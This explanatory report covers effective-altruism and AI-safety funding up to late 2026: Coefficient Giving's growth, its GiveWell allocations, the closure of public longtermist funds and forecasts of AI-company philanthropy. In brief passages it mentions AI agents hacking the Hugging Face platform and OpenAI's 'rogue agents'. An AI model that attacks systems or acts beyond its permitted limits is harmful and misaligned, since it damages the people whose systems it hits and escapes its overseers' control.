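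Other readers feared the opposite, that new causes would crowd out EA's principles. One reader would be concerned if AI took up more than 50–60% of discussion, because a range of causes shows newcomers that people can share those principles and still disagree. MacAskill compared EA to Y Combinator, which will invest in any promising start-up. He believed that about 90% of its recent companies worked on AI, because that was where it expected the most money, though the only source he found put the share at "over 50%" for an early 2024 group. The comparison shows that an organisation can concentrate on one area without giving up its principles. But a movement that tries to improve the distant future can't check its choices as an investor can, by seeing within a few years whether its companies make money.

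hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, argued that CEA's focus on growth was itself in conflict with the principles. hbesceli had worked at CEA for most of the previous decade and had managed its grants to local groups. The main way of judging those groups was to look for members who had gone on to important jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to push people towards jobs that CEA would recognise as important, whether or not it was the right advice.

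The same problem could affect MacAskill's targets. If a funder wanted 15% of members to work on the new causes, organisers would have a reason to steer people toward them. MacAskill seemed aware of this, since he warned against relying on metrics to improve a culture and wanted people to decide for themselves where they could do the most good. His percentages are safer as a description of what a healthy movement might look like than as goals.

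MacAskill and hbesceli agreed more about EA's public image. MacAskill wrote that after FTX, the movement's leaders had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand rather than what was true. He argued that EA would be controversial whatever they did, so they might as well be honest. hbesceli thought FTX had damaged trust more than the brand, and that better publicity could not repair that trust. hbesceli was less sure about MacAskill's suggestion that experienced effective altruists had something like a civic duty to take part in the movement. hbesceli thought many had stopped taking part because community-building was designed to influence them and offered them little.

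Koehler was more cheerful on the forum, writing that EA had recovered from a quiet period after FTX. Koehler said long-standing members still did the work and discussed it with one another, even if they rarely posted or went to local groups. Koehler accepted that forecasts of AGI arriving sooner left less time for open-ended debate, and that people could reasonably be sad about that.

### What people had adopted by late 2026

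The essay was popular, scoring 477 on the EA Forum soon after publication, but readers can vote for a proposal without changing what they do. 80,000 Hours and BlueDot, the clearest examples of organisations teaching or promoting the wider agenda, had begun doing so before it appeared. A new donation fund for transformative AI later cited the essay.

CEA changed less. In February 2026 Robinson and Howie repeated its commitment to the principles-first approach and listed its priorities as growing the community, improving the brand and diversifying funding. None of these required CEA to take up the new causes. It did expect to relaunch the Long-Term Future Fund, which it now ran, under a new name and with a different scope. For the rest of the year it aimed to increase participation by another 10–15% while preparing for faster growth from 2027.

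The new course closest to MacAskill's proposal came from AIS Collab, which runs AI safety courses. *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course* (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026) invited people to a nine-week programme that draws on Forethought's research. Participants would spend five weeks discussing subjects such as power concentration and AI character, then four weeks on a project of their own. The organisers wanted people who already knew EA or AI safety and might switch to the new field.

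They planned groups of only four to eight people, the first tentatively in August, and described the existing field as a handful of researchers. This fits MacAskill's prediction that many people would discuss the new causes before many could work on them. Money did not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Soon after the essay appeared, an Open Philanthropy staff member commented that their team was willing to fund projects in more of these areas than it received applications for.

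## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and scales its AI work

Open Philanthropy could make such an offer because it was the largest funder of AI safety. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work that year, about six times as much as in 2024. Most of its AI grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes, and it gave far less to work on other effects of AI.

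### How the funder works

The charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, started Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff find and recommend grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz have the final say over their own money.

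The two donors usually take the advice. But Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023, reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that both had become more involved and would influence some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone.

Other donors provided about 15% of the money in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of the total. Berger (2025) pointed out in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this money cannot be moved freely between causes. Someone who gives to fight lead poisoning has not agreed to pay for AI research. The split between causes therefore depends on what donors want as well as what staff think would do the most good.

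Since November 2025, each of Coefficient Giving's programmes has been a fund that outside donors can join. Each fund displays its own selection of grants, and Coefficient Giving no longer keeps them all in one database (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). The old database generally left out grants from other donors, but without it outsiders have to rely mostly on the totals that Coefficient Giving publishes. Its main totals for AI don't separate alignment from newer subjects such as power concentration.

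### Three changes of name

In May 2023 Open Philanthropy still had a "longtermist" portfolio, which included AI and biosecurity, and a global health and wellbeing portfolio, which also funded work on farm animals and science. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* used both names. Later that year Open Philanthropy renamed the longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Berger's reason was that AI and biological threats could also endanger many people in the near future.

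Claire Zabel had argued much the same in her 2022 memo. Her team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Community Growth*. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grants to reduce catastrophic risks had not yet increased much, and that the 2023 expansion had been more in staff than in grants.

On 15 October 2025, the AI programme changed its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving explained in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that the old name had led some people to think it opposed AI, or technology in general. It also wanted room for projects that help society gain more from AI, a kind of work it considered promising but still poorly understood.

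The funder said that the "vast majority" of its AI work would still aim at reducing catastrophic risk and that it would choose grants as before, though it expected to broaden the work over time. In a LessWrong post, *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, staff added that they still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible". They were also potentially interested in "better futures", the title MacAskill had given a series two months earlier.

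The whole organisation changed its name on 18 November. This was the best-known of the three changes but the least relevant to AGI, because the reasons for it had little to do with AI. The organisation wanted to attract more donors, but it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many outsiders thought the two were the same. It chose the new name because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with (Coefficient Giving, 2025). "Open" had also stopped fitting, since the organisation no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert.

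### Why the balance moved towards catastrophic risks

Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's money went to health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work. Staff began to reconsider this split late that year, mainly because the assets available for grants had fallen by almost half and a rival funder, FTX's charitable arm, had collapsed. The fall in assets was largely due to the drop in Meta's share price.

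Berger argued that a loss of assets should affect health grants more than grants to prevent catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most health grants do between 9 and 11 units of good per dollar, while catastrophe grants do either 2 or 50. If a funder with less money has to raise its minimum from 9 to 10.5, it drops most of its health grants but keeps all its catastrophe grants, since the ones it was making do 50.

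The collapse of FTX had the same effect. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. After the collapse, it expected future spending on catastrophic risks to be less than half of what it had previously expected. When staff lack better data, they assume that returns are logarithmic. Under that assumption, as in the usual ranking of causes, halving the money in a field doubles what the next dollar achieves.

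This calculation depends on a forecast about FTX that Berger called optimistic, "very wrongly, in hindsight." If nobody should have counted on those billions, extra money for reducing catastrophic risks had been more valuable all along, and the new plan partly corrected an old mistake. Berger also gave AI as a reason. Its rapid progress had raised his estimate of the stakes, governments had become more willing to act, and few other philanthropists were funding the work.

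Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. It also decided to cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Open Philanthropy still gave only about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, which Berger later considered too little. It had failed to hire an outside senior specialist to run the programme and was disappointed by the results of earlier grants. It had also been slow to see that better AI systems were making safety research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models.

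In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a call for proposals on technical AI safety, initially for at least $40 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), this helped raise the year's spending on technical safety to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. The organisation as a whole directed more than $1 billion that year, its highest total so far.

The largest AI figures cover more than research. The totals in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) also include security, such as protecting AI models from theft, and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting them as they enter the field).

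| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | no separate figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

The second row includes the first, so adding them would count the research twice. The second row does not mention AI governance and policy, so total AI spending may be higher. It also includes promised funding, which can cover several years. For example, one recent recommendation was more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned.

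Growth accelerated in 2026, although Berger had warned in March that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year because staff time might be better spent creating organisations that could absorb more money later. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the work in the second row of the table, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Emily Oehlsen, the president, had taken charge of the AI grants in March 2025. According to the September post, the main reasons for the rush were that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that new donors might soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so early funding can prepare them to use later donations well.

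Berger's views changed gradually. He had started out in global health, and for several years he expected AI progress to slow down. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had, but he noted that extrapolating from past growth is also how people talk themselves into financial bubbles. Tuna described a similar change in her interview. She had always been glad that colleagues worked on AI, but she began to feel the urgency herself only as evidence of progress built up.

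Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions make sense if AGI may be close, but they leave less time to find reasons against a grant. Coefficient Giving says it mainly removed steps that caused delay, especially for proposals that were clearly good enough.

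### How much wider the AI work became

The biggest recent grants went mainly to established subjects. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and was adding programmes on the economics of AI. With the Redwood recommendation, the total is almost $300 million, more than three-quarters of it for Resolution and Redwood, which study how to keep AI systems safe.

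Preventing catastrophes is a wider aim than alignment. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen listed the dangers that most concerned them in 2025: loss of control, biological weapons, authoritarian governments that use AI to entrench their power, and changes too fast for institutions to handle. The funder had therefore accepted part of the case for working on power concentration before it changed the programme's name. Berger and Oehlsen were much less interested in smaller harms, and thought that many of the rules proposed to prevent those harms were too restrictive.

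Coefficient Giving's AI governance *Request for Proposals* invited applications on six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants could propose to study how countries might verify an agreement on AI, or how quickly AI might speed up its own development. But every project had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, so a study of AI's effects on ordinary office jobs would probably have failed unless it showed such a connection.

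The call closed on 25 January 2026, and Coefficient Giving hadn't decided when to issue another. It expected its governance grants to keep growing, but wanted more of its staff to look for gaps themselves instead of reading applications. This may have made it harder for outsiders with unusual ideas to have them considered, even as the budget grew.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a broader call, open until further notice, that covers training, events, media and career advice in fields including the economics of AI. Possible projects include a workshop on governing AI-driven explosive growth and a book about society before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI. These projects would suit much of Forethought's agenda. However, the programme mostly funds ways of bringing people into a field, so most of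 their research needs other funding.

The funder also lost some of its own capacity for this kind of thinking. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of the funder's longest-serving staff on broad AI strategy, had left. He was glad that such people could find good places to work at organisations such as Forethought and METR, which evaluates AI systems. But he saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money, and was considering rebuilding a research team to close it.

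Berger described another limit on the funder's giving in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Smith asked why the funder didn't invest more in American democracy, given that it might be falling apart. Berger said the funder did spend on the United States, but that other problems attracted less support. His answer follows from ranking causes by neglectedness, since many American foundations already care about democracy. It is less convincing for the danger that someone uses AI to seize power, which very few of those foundations study.

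### Taxing a country where wages are shrinking

In June 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, on the effects of AI that its main AI fund doesn't cover. It offered $10–30 million for work on outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous", especially in poor and middle-income countries. Coefficient Giving admitted that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth didn't consider the possibility of transformative AI.

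Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice for its researchers, required applicants to prepare for a world that AI has already changed and stressed that the money was not for building AI tools, such as an app that diagnoses malaria. For instance, if AI designs new medicines far more quickly, poor countries may need more capacity to run clinical trials and approve the results, and work on building that capacity would have to start years before the medicines arrive.

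One suggested project concerns taxes. AI could replace workers in call centres and software outsourcing, or lead companies to move production back to rich countries. Governments would then collect less tax on wages while more people needed help.

In an invented example, a country has a national income of $100 billion, half wages and half profits. The government collects 20% of wages but only 6% of profits, which companies can hide or move abroad more easily. Leaving other taxes aside, it raises $10 billion from wages and $3 billion from profits. If AI moves $10 billion of income from workers to the owners of local companies, tax on wages falls to $8 billion and tax on profits rises to $3.6 billion. The government then has 11% less to spend, even though national income hasn't changed.

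If the $10 billion goes to foreign AI companies that the government can't tax, revenue falls 15% to $11 billion. The government could try to recover the missing $2 billion with a tax on what people buy. If people spend 80% of the remaining $90 billion, it would need to collect another 2.8% of their spending. But that would also take money from the workers who had just lost their wages, so the government might want to tax foreign digital services or profits first.

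The choice among these options depends on what a particular tax office can collect. Coefficient Giving suggested studying the question in three or four countries through a 12- to 18-month programme costing between $100,000 and $1 million. If a $1 million programme helped this government recover 1% of the missing $2 billion for one year, it would bring in 20 times its cost.

The example may exaggerate the direct loss for the poorest countries, where many people work informally and pay little tax on their wages. It also assumes that officials use the advice. Coefficient Giving said it was very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to practical effects. For larger sums, it suggested placing a small team inside a government to redesign cash payments for people who lose their income.

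This is the clearest case of the funder widening its AI work beyond catastrophic risk, but it is small. Even $30 million would be at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. Health and wellbeing staff were to allocate the money, outside the main AI fund.

### Did AI crowd out global health?

Critics of the turn to AI often worry that it takes money from people who are already poor and sick. Open Philanthropy's 2023 decisions support this objection. In the same review, it planned to double spending on catastrophic risks and cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations. That support had fallen to $87 million by 2024, a quarter of the 2022 figure.

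Part of the money that was cut went to other health programmes, which Open Philanthropy planned to maintain or expand because it thought research and advocacy could achieve more per dollar. Berger also noted that GiveWell had become good at attracting other donors. These explanations are reasonable, but the review also compared the two portfolios and favoured catastrophic risks. Because assets had just fallen, spending more on catastrophic risks left less money for the other portfolio.

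The objection applies much less to 2026. Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, but in July it raised the figure to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. GiveWell made $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

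In August, Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, a $276 million joint grant with GiveWell for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million, partly from the new allocation.

In 2024 the funder committed about twice as much to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as to GiveWell's recommendations. After increasing the amount for GiveWell's recommendations from the original $175 million, it expected to give about $1 billion to each. Without the increase, the AI work would have received almost six times as much as GiveWell's recommendations.

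The belief that AGI may be near also became an argument for spending more on health. Coefficient Giving reasoned in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less aid. If, for example, there is a 30% chance of this within ten years, money that a health donor saves for ten years has a 30% chance of arriving when hardly anyone needs it, which is a good reason to give more of it now.

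This was a secondary reason. The funder lowered its standard for health grants mainly because it expected much more money later, from Good Ventures and others. It had aimed to buy a year of healthy life for about $50, and would now pay $100. The least cost-effective grants to qualify would do only half as much good per dollar as before, but more people would get help now, and charities would have time to grow before the new donors arrived.

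Coefficient Giving called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The future money depends partly on volatile assets, and the funder said it might never arrive. If it doesn't, charities that have hired staff and entered new regions may have to shrink. GiveWell has already had to plan around such changes, because after the 2023 decision it did not expect the funder's support to continue past 2025.

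The $1 billion therefore addresses the objection for one year. If the surge ends and AI spending stays at its current level, the gap between the two could be wider in 2027 than it was in 2024. Berger also acknowledged in his March letter that some budget decisions between causes were still zero-sum, even though nearly every fund had more money.

Some people had the opposite objection to the increase. In *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, Dalva called it a bad decision, assuming that it took money from other causes, but became much less opposed when another user replied that there was little trade-off. Dalva also asked where to find an overview of a year's grants and learned that the funder now displays only selected ones. In the discussion of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commenter wanted more support for other approaches, such as judging charities by how much they improve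 people's own sense of wellbeing. Supporting these approaches seems a sensible use for small donations when one evaluator suddenly has so much money to allocate.

### Too few people to give the money away

GiveWell could take the extra money partly because its own researchers would decide how to spend it. Coefficient Giving had no similar partner for AI, and its staff were already short of time. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff working on them only doubled. Berger later admitted that the organisation had hired too slowly.

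Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across all causes in 2026. But good candidates for AI jobs could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and some thought safety work there was just as useful. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its work.

The shortage affects which grants it can make. Recommending $70 million for an organisation the funder already knows requires one large investigation, while giving the same sum to 70 new projects requires 70 smaller ones, often in subjects where nobody on staff is an expert. Established fields have more organisations that can take a large grant, so a funder in a hurry will tend to favour those fields even if it likes the newer ideas. An Open Philanthropy staff member noted in 2025 that the newer areas also lacked applications, which makes this harder to change.

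Berger acknowledged that helping to create an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, but wrote that it can bring greater benefits later. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. The funder planned to use talent scouts, pay a bounty for successful referrals, and hold workshops and pitch days.

Tailwind's organisers compared the institutions they wanted to accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. The work of such institutions goes beyond alignment research, because somebody has to check what AI companies do as well as how their models behave. The project is meant to make grantmakers' work easier, but in the short run it adds to that work because each new founder needs a grantmaker's attention.

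Another solution would be to give large sums to other grantmakers and let them choose the grants. Coefficient Giving does this through GiveWell, but Berger doubted that it saves much work in general, because another organisation's staff must then assess the grants. That argument holds if suitable staff are equally hard to find everywhere, though it is weaker if some people would assess grants for a smaller fund but wouldn't or couldn't work at Coefficient Giving.

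### Relying on one couple's fortune

Using other grantmakers would also spread decisions more widely. Smith reported that Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune had provided most of the $7 billion the funder had given away by September 2026. Whole fields therefore depend on the couple's wealth and preferences. Their assets roughly halved in 2022, and their decision to withdraw from some subjects, including digital minds, left grantees looking for money elsewhere.

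In 2023, when politicians began to take AI risk seriously, some people argued that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Berger welcomed hard questions and replied that the funder supported people who disagreed with one another. It had funded one group that found AI could help untrained people develop dangerous pathogens and another that found AI made little difference to the risk of a biological attack. It had also awarded a prize to researchers who strongly challenged its views on AI.

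These are good examples of tolerance, but researchers on both sides of an argument still depend on the same funder to renew their grants, and people whose questions don't interest it may never get to take part. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

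Coefficient Giving says it wants this to change, at least in global health. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it hoped the field would become "less dependent on any single funder, including us". It offered up to $10 million to people who want to develop a new fund, and $10–50 million or more to funds that are ready to operate. Each fund would have a manager responsible for solving one problem and would need the potential to spend at least $100 million from other donors.

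By November 2025, outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice over two years, mostly to global health, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Global health needs new donors less than AI safety does, because it already has the Gates Foundation and several other large funders. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving said that more than 20 other philanthropists were willing to hear about promising grants. That gives applicants a few more chances at funding, but they still have to convince Coefficient Giving's staff first.

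## Public funds for the long-term future close and an AI fund opens

Small projects could also get money from public funds, which pool donations from many people and have specialists choose the grants. Two of the best known, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund (originally the Longtermism Fund), closed in 2026. The name of the fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund refers only to AI.

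Together the two funds had given away less than $39 million in nine years, about a ninth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in August 2026. The funds mattered more than their size suggests, because they made grants too small for most large funders and let people with ordinary incomes take part. Their closure could suggest that effective altruists had given up on longtermism, although the people who closed them gave other reasons.

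### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that housed it. The average grant was about $43,000.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers wanted to step back, partly because other work seemed more valuable. Most had always made grants part-time, since the fund preferred the judgement of people who spend most of their week doing research or running organisations. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors coordinate their grants. Other funders had also begun to make many of the grants that almost nobody besides the fund was making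 in 2017.

Legal friction was another reason. Parikh was often most excited about unusual grants, such as grants to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy, but these took a lot of time and created legal and reputational risks for CEA. Parikh had begun to rule out ideas because they would be awkward for CEA to handle, and thought this compromise was reasonable for CEA but no longer personally worth making.

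Parikh also doubted that the field's biggest shortage was of people to assess applications. Parikh thought the field needed people who notice important ideas early and act on them, and that full-time grantmakers rarely learn enough about any one subject to do this. EA Funds had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised a lot of money after Karolina Sarek began running it full-time. Both views are plausible, since a full-time team can answer applicants faster, while a working researcher may be better at judging a strange research proposal.

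Parikh's reasons explain why the managers left, but not why the fund's subject changed. CEA had been planning a new name and scope since at least February 2026. Parikh argued that the fund should have a new name because the old fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should have to earn its own reputation.

### What the Transformative AI Fund pays for

The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept roughly $2.8 million to distribute themselves and gave $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. EA Funds appointed Lowe Lundin, who had run an AI grants programme at the Astralis Foundation, as its full-time head. Parikh became an adviser.

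The new fund supports people who are starting something, whether alone or within an existing organisation. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Most will go to technical AI safety, AI governance, and supporting work such as training and forecasting. For now, the fund will pay for work on biological or nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds said it saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had little expertise in them.

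The fund also accepts applications on digital sentience, "flourishing futures" (making the future better, as well as avoiding disaster) and other subjects from MacAskill's essay about EA in the age of AGI. But EA Funds expects these to be a "small minority" of grants. If the new fund's average grant were the same size as the old one's, its seed money would pay for about 20 grants. If one in ten went to these subjects, they would receive two grants totaling less than $100,000.

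This somewhat understates how far the fund widened, because its main focus includes "post-AGI governance", which could cover several problems on MacAskill's list. The small share for other subjects also seems to be more a forecast than a limit, since EA Funds says it expects fewer applications on them. But if people who work on digital minds read the forecast and decide not to apply, that could help make it true.

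EA Funds wants to give quick answers, but it did not promise a response time at launch. It said the first months would be slower and asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. It planned to publish the first one before the end of 2026. The new fund also has to work within CEA's legal limits. Parikh understood that CEA was improving its procedures for unusual grants, which matters a great deal because the fund hopes to support individuals and move fast.

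### Longview's public and private funds

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, launched its public fund in August 2022. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give away part of their income, helped create the fund and at first wrote its reports. Longview had renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed it for Giving What We Can. Longview renamed the fund in the same year that other organisations replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks".

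The fund continued to support work on several dangers under its new name. Its 2024 report lists $733,000 for six European groups working on the EU's AI Act, $210,000 for promoting alternatives to nuclear deterrence, and $150,000 for advice on biosecurity and AI policy. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025).

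Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it would close its Emerging Challenges Fund after one last round of grants. By then the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. Longview explained that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, while its own comparative advantage is in advising major donors.

Longview directed over $50 million in 2025. Its public fund brought in about 3% of that amount, and required public reports and grants that a wide range of donors could understand. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. This payout was about three times what the public fund gave away in four years.

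Longview offers its private funds to people who give more than $100,000. Its reports to them are unpublished, which lets it support confidential or riskier projects. That may well lead to better grants, but outsiders can't check whether it does. The public fund could also give grantees thousands of small donors, which a private fund can't easily do. Longview had looked for grantees that would benefit from this, because such support helps an organisation show that it is independent of large funders and of the AI industry.

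### Giving What We Can runs out of recommendations

In its closing message, Longview suggested that donors consider Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund instead. But since 2023 that fund had given money to only two other funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Giving What We Can normally evaluates the people who choose grants and relies on those who pass, rather than assessing each charity itself. Because the Transformative AI Fund had a new team and a different scope, Giving What We Can decided that its assessment of the old fund no longer applied. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight possible evaluators and found only one available and ready for assessment, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. The only candidate for 2026 therefore worked on a risk that the new AI fund mostly excludes.

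Giving What We Can planned to finish that assessment by December. Donations that arrived before October would go to the two closing funds for their last grants. Where later donations went would depend on the results, but Giving What We Can didn't expect to give all of the last quarter's money to nuclear policy, because its donors had different views about which risks matter most. It would hold the rest for a larger set of evaluations in early 2027, which EA Funds had agreed to join. If nobody passed, Giving What We Can's researchers would probably choose grants themselves.

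Waiting has a drawback if AGI may be close, but it fits the reason people use an evaluator. Donors who didn't want to wait could give directly to the new AI fund, the nuclear fund or a fund run by Founders Pledge. Giving What We Can listed all three without recommending them.

### Was longtermism dropped?

In 2022, donors could choose between a Longtermism Fund and a Long-Term Future Fund. By late 2026, neither name was in use, and donors had lost two public funds that could support work on pandemics or nuclear war for its own sake.

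The grants changed much less than the funds' names. Parikh noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had been broadly longtermist on paper but had mostly focused on AI risk for several years. The new fund made that narrower focus official. It can still support some plainly longtermist work, since MacAskill's argument for improving the futures in which humanity survives depends on how much the long-run future matters.

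The inference fits Longview even less well. Longview had dropped the word "longtermism" almost three years before it closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, and it kept working on nuclear risk. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026), a consortium Longview had founded with two other funders awarded $5.44 million in January 2026 to 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications. That is more than the Emerging Challenges Fund granted in its entire existence. Longview moved away from small donors, but there is little sign that it narrowed its work to AI.

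The closures suggest that people who give a few hundred dollars had become less important to grantmakers who expected to advise much richer donors. Parikh mentioned that other funders were interested in how to spend billions of dollars from the employees of AI companies. The closures are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about the distant future.

### The expected wave of AI money

The best-known estimate of that money comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) predicted in May that AI wealth would add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. Americans already give about $600 billion a year.

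The lower figure comes from three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion at the time. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Ransohoff assumed they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. Anthropic's employees had set aside shares for charity, which the company matches. Ransohoff put the total at about $370 billion and assumed donors would try to spend 10% of it a year. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the annual figure would be around $110 billion, which Ransohoff rounded down to $100 billion.

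Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives enough detail to update its part of the estimate:

| | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 | Value at $83 a share, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | $60 billion | $66 billion |
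| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced in October | not included | $70 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | OpenAI not yet listed |

The money linked to Anthropic had grown on paper from $150 billion to almost $250 billion, but the pledged shares may not become grants soon, or at all. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

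The rate of spending is even less certain than the total. In Asterisk's conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year. Ransohoff's 10% is not fully comparable, because it applies to money already promised to charity, while Reich's figure seems to describe rich people's giving more generally.

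Reich also worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax deduction immediately but let them decide later which charities to support. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that rough figure but said some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime, which an average doesn't show.

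The OpenAI Foundation would account for $22 billion, or 60%, of the forecast $37 billion if it spent at a rate of 10% a year. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. To reach $22 billion, it would have to spend about 20 times that minimum.

Berger called Ransohoff's figures reasonable as rough orders of magnitude, but thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests. Reich saw a case for more giving as well as less, since donors who expect AGI to bring abundance may want to give quickly.

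### Why organisations may be scarcer than money

Ransohoff compared $50 billion a year with the budgets of organisations that these donors respect. It would pay for six Gates Foundations, 100 GiveWells or 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Ransohoff thought American charities in general could absorb the money fairly easily, but asked whether there would be enough projects that these donors found compelling, since they wouldn't spend it otherwise.

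*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* rejects that last step, because American giving grew by $30 billion in the previous year. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and suggests developing and distributing new vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people.

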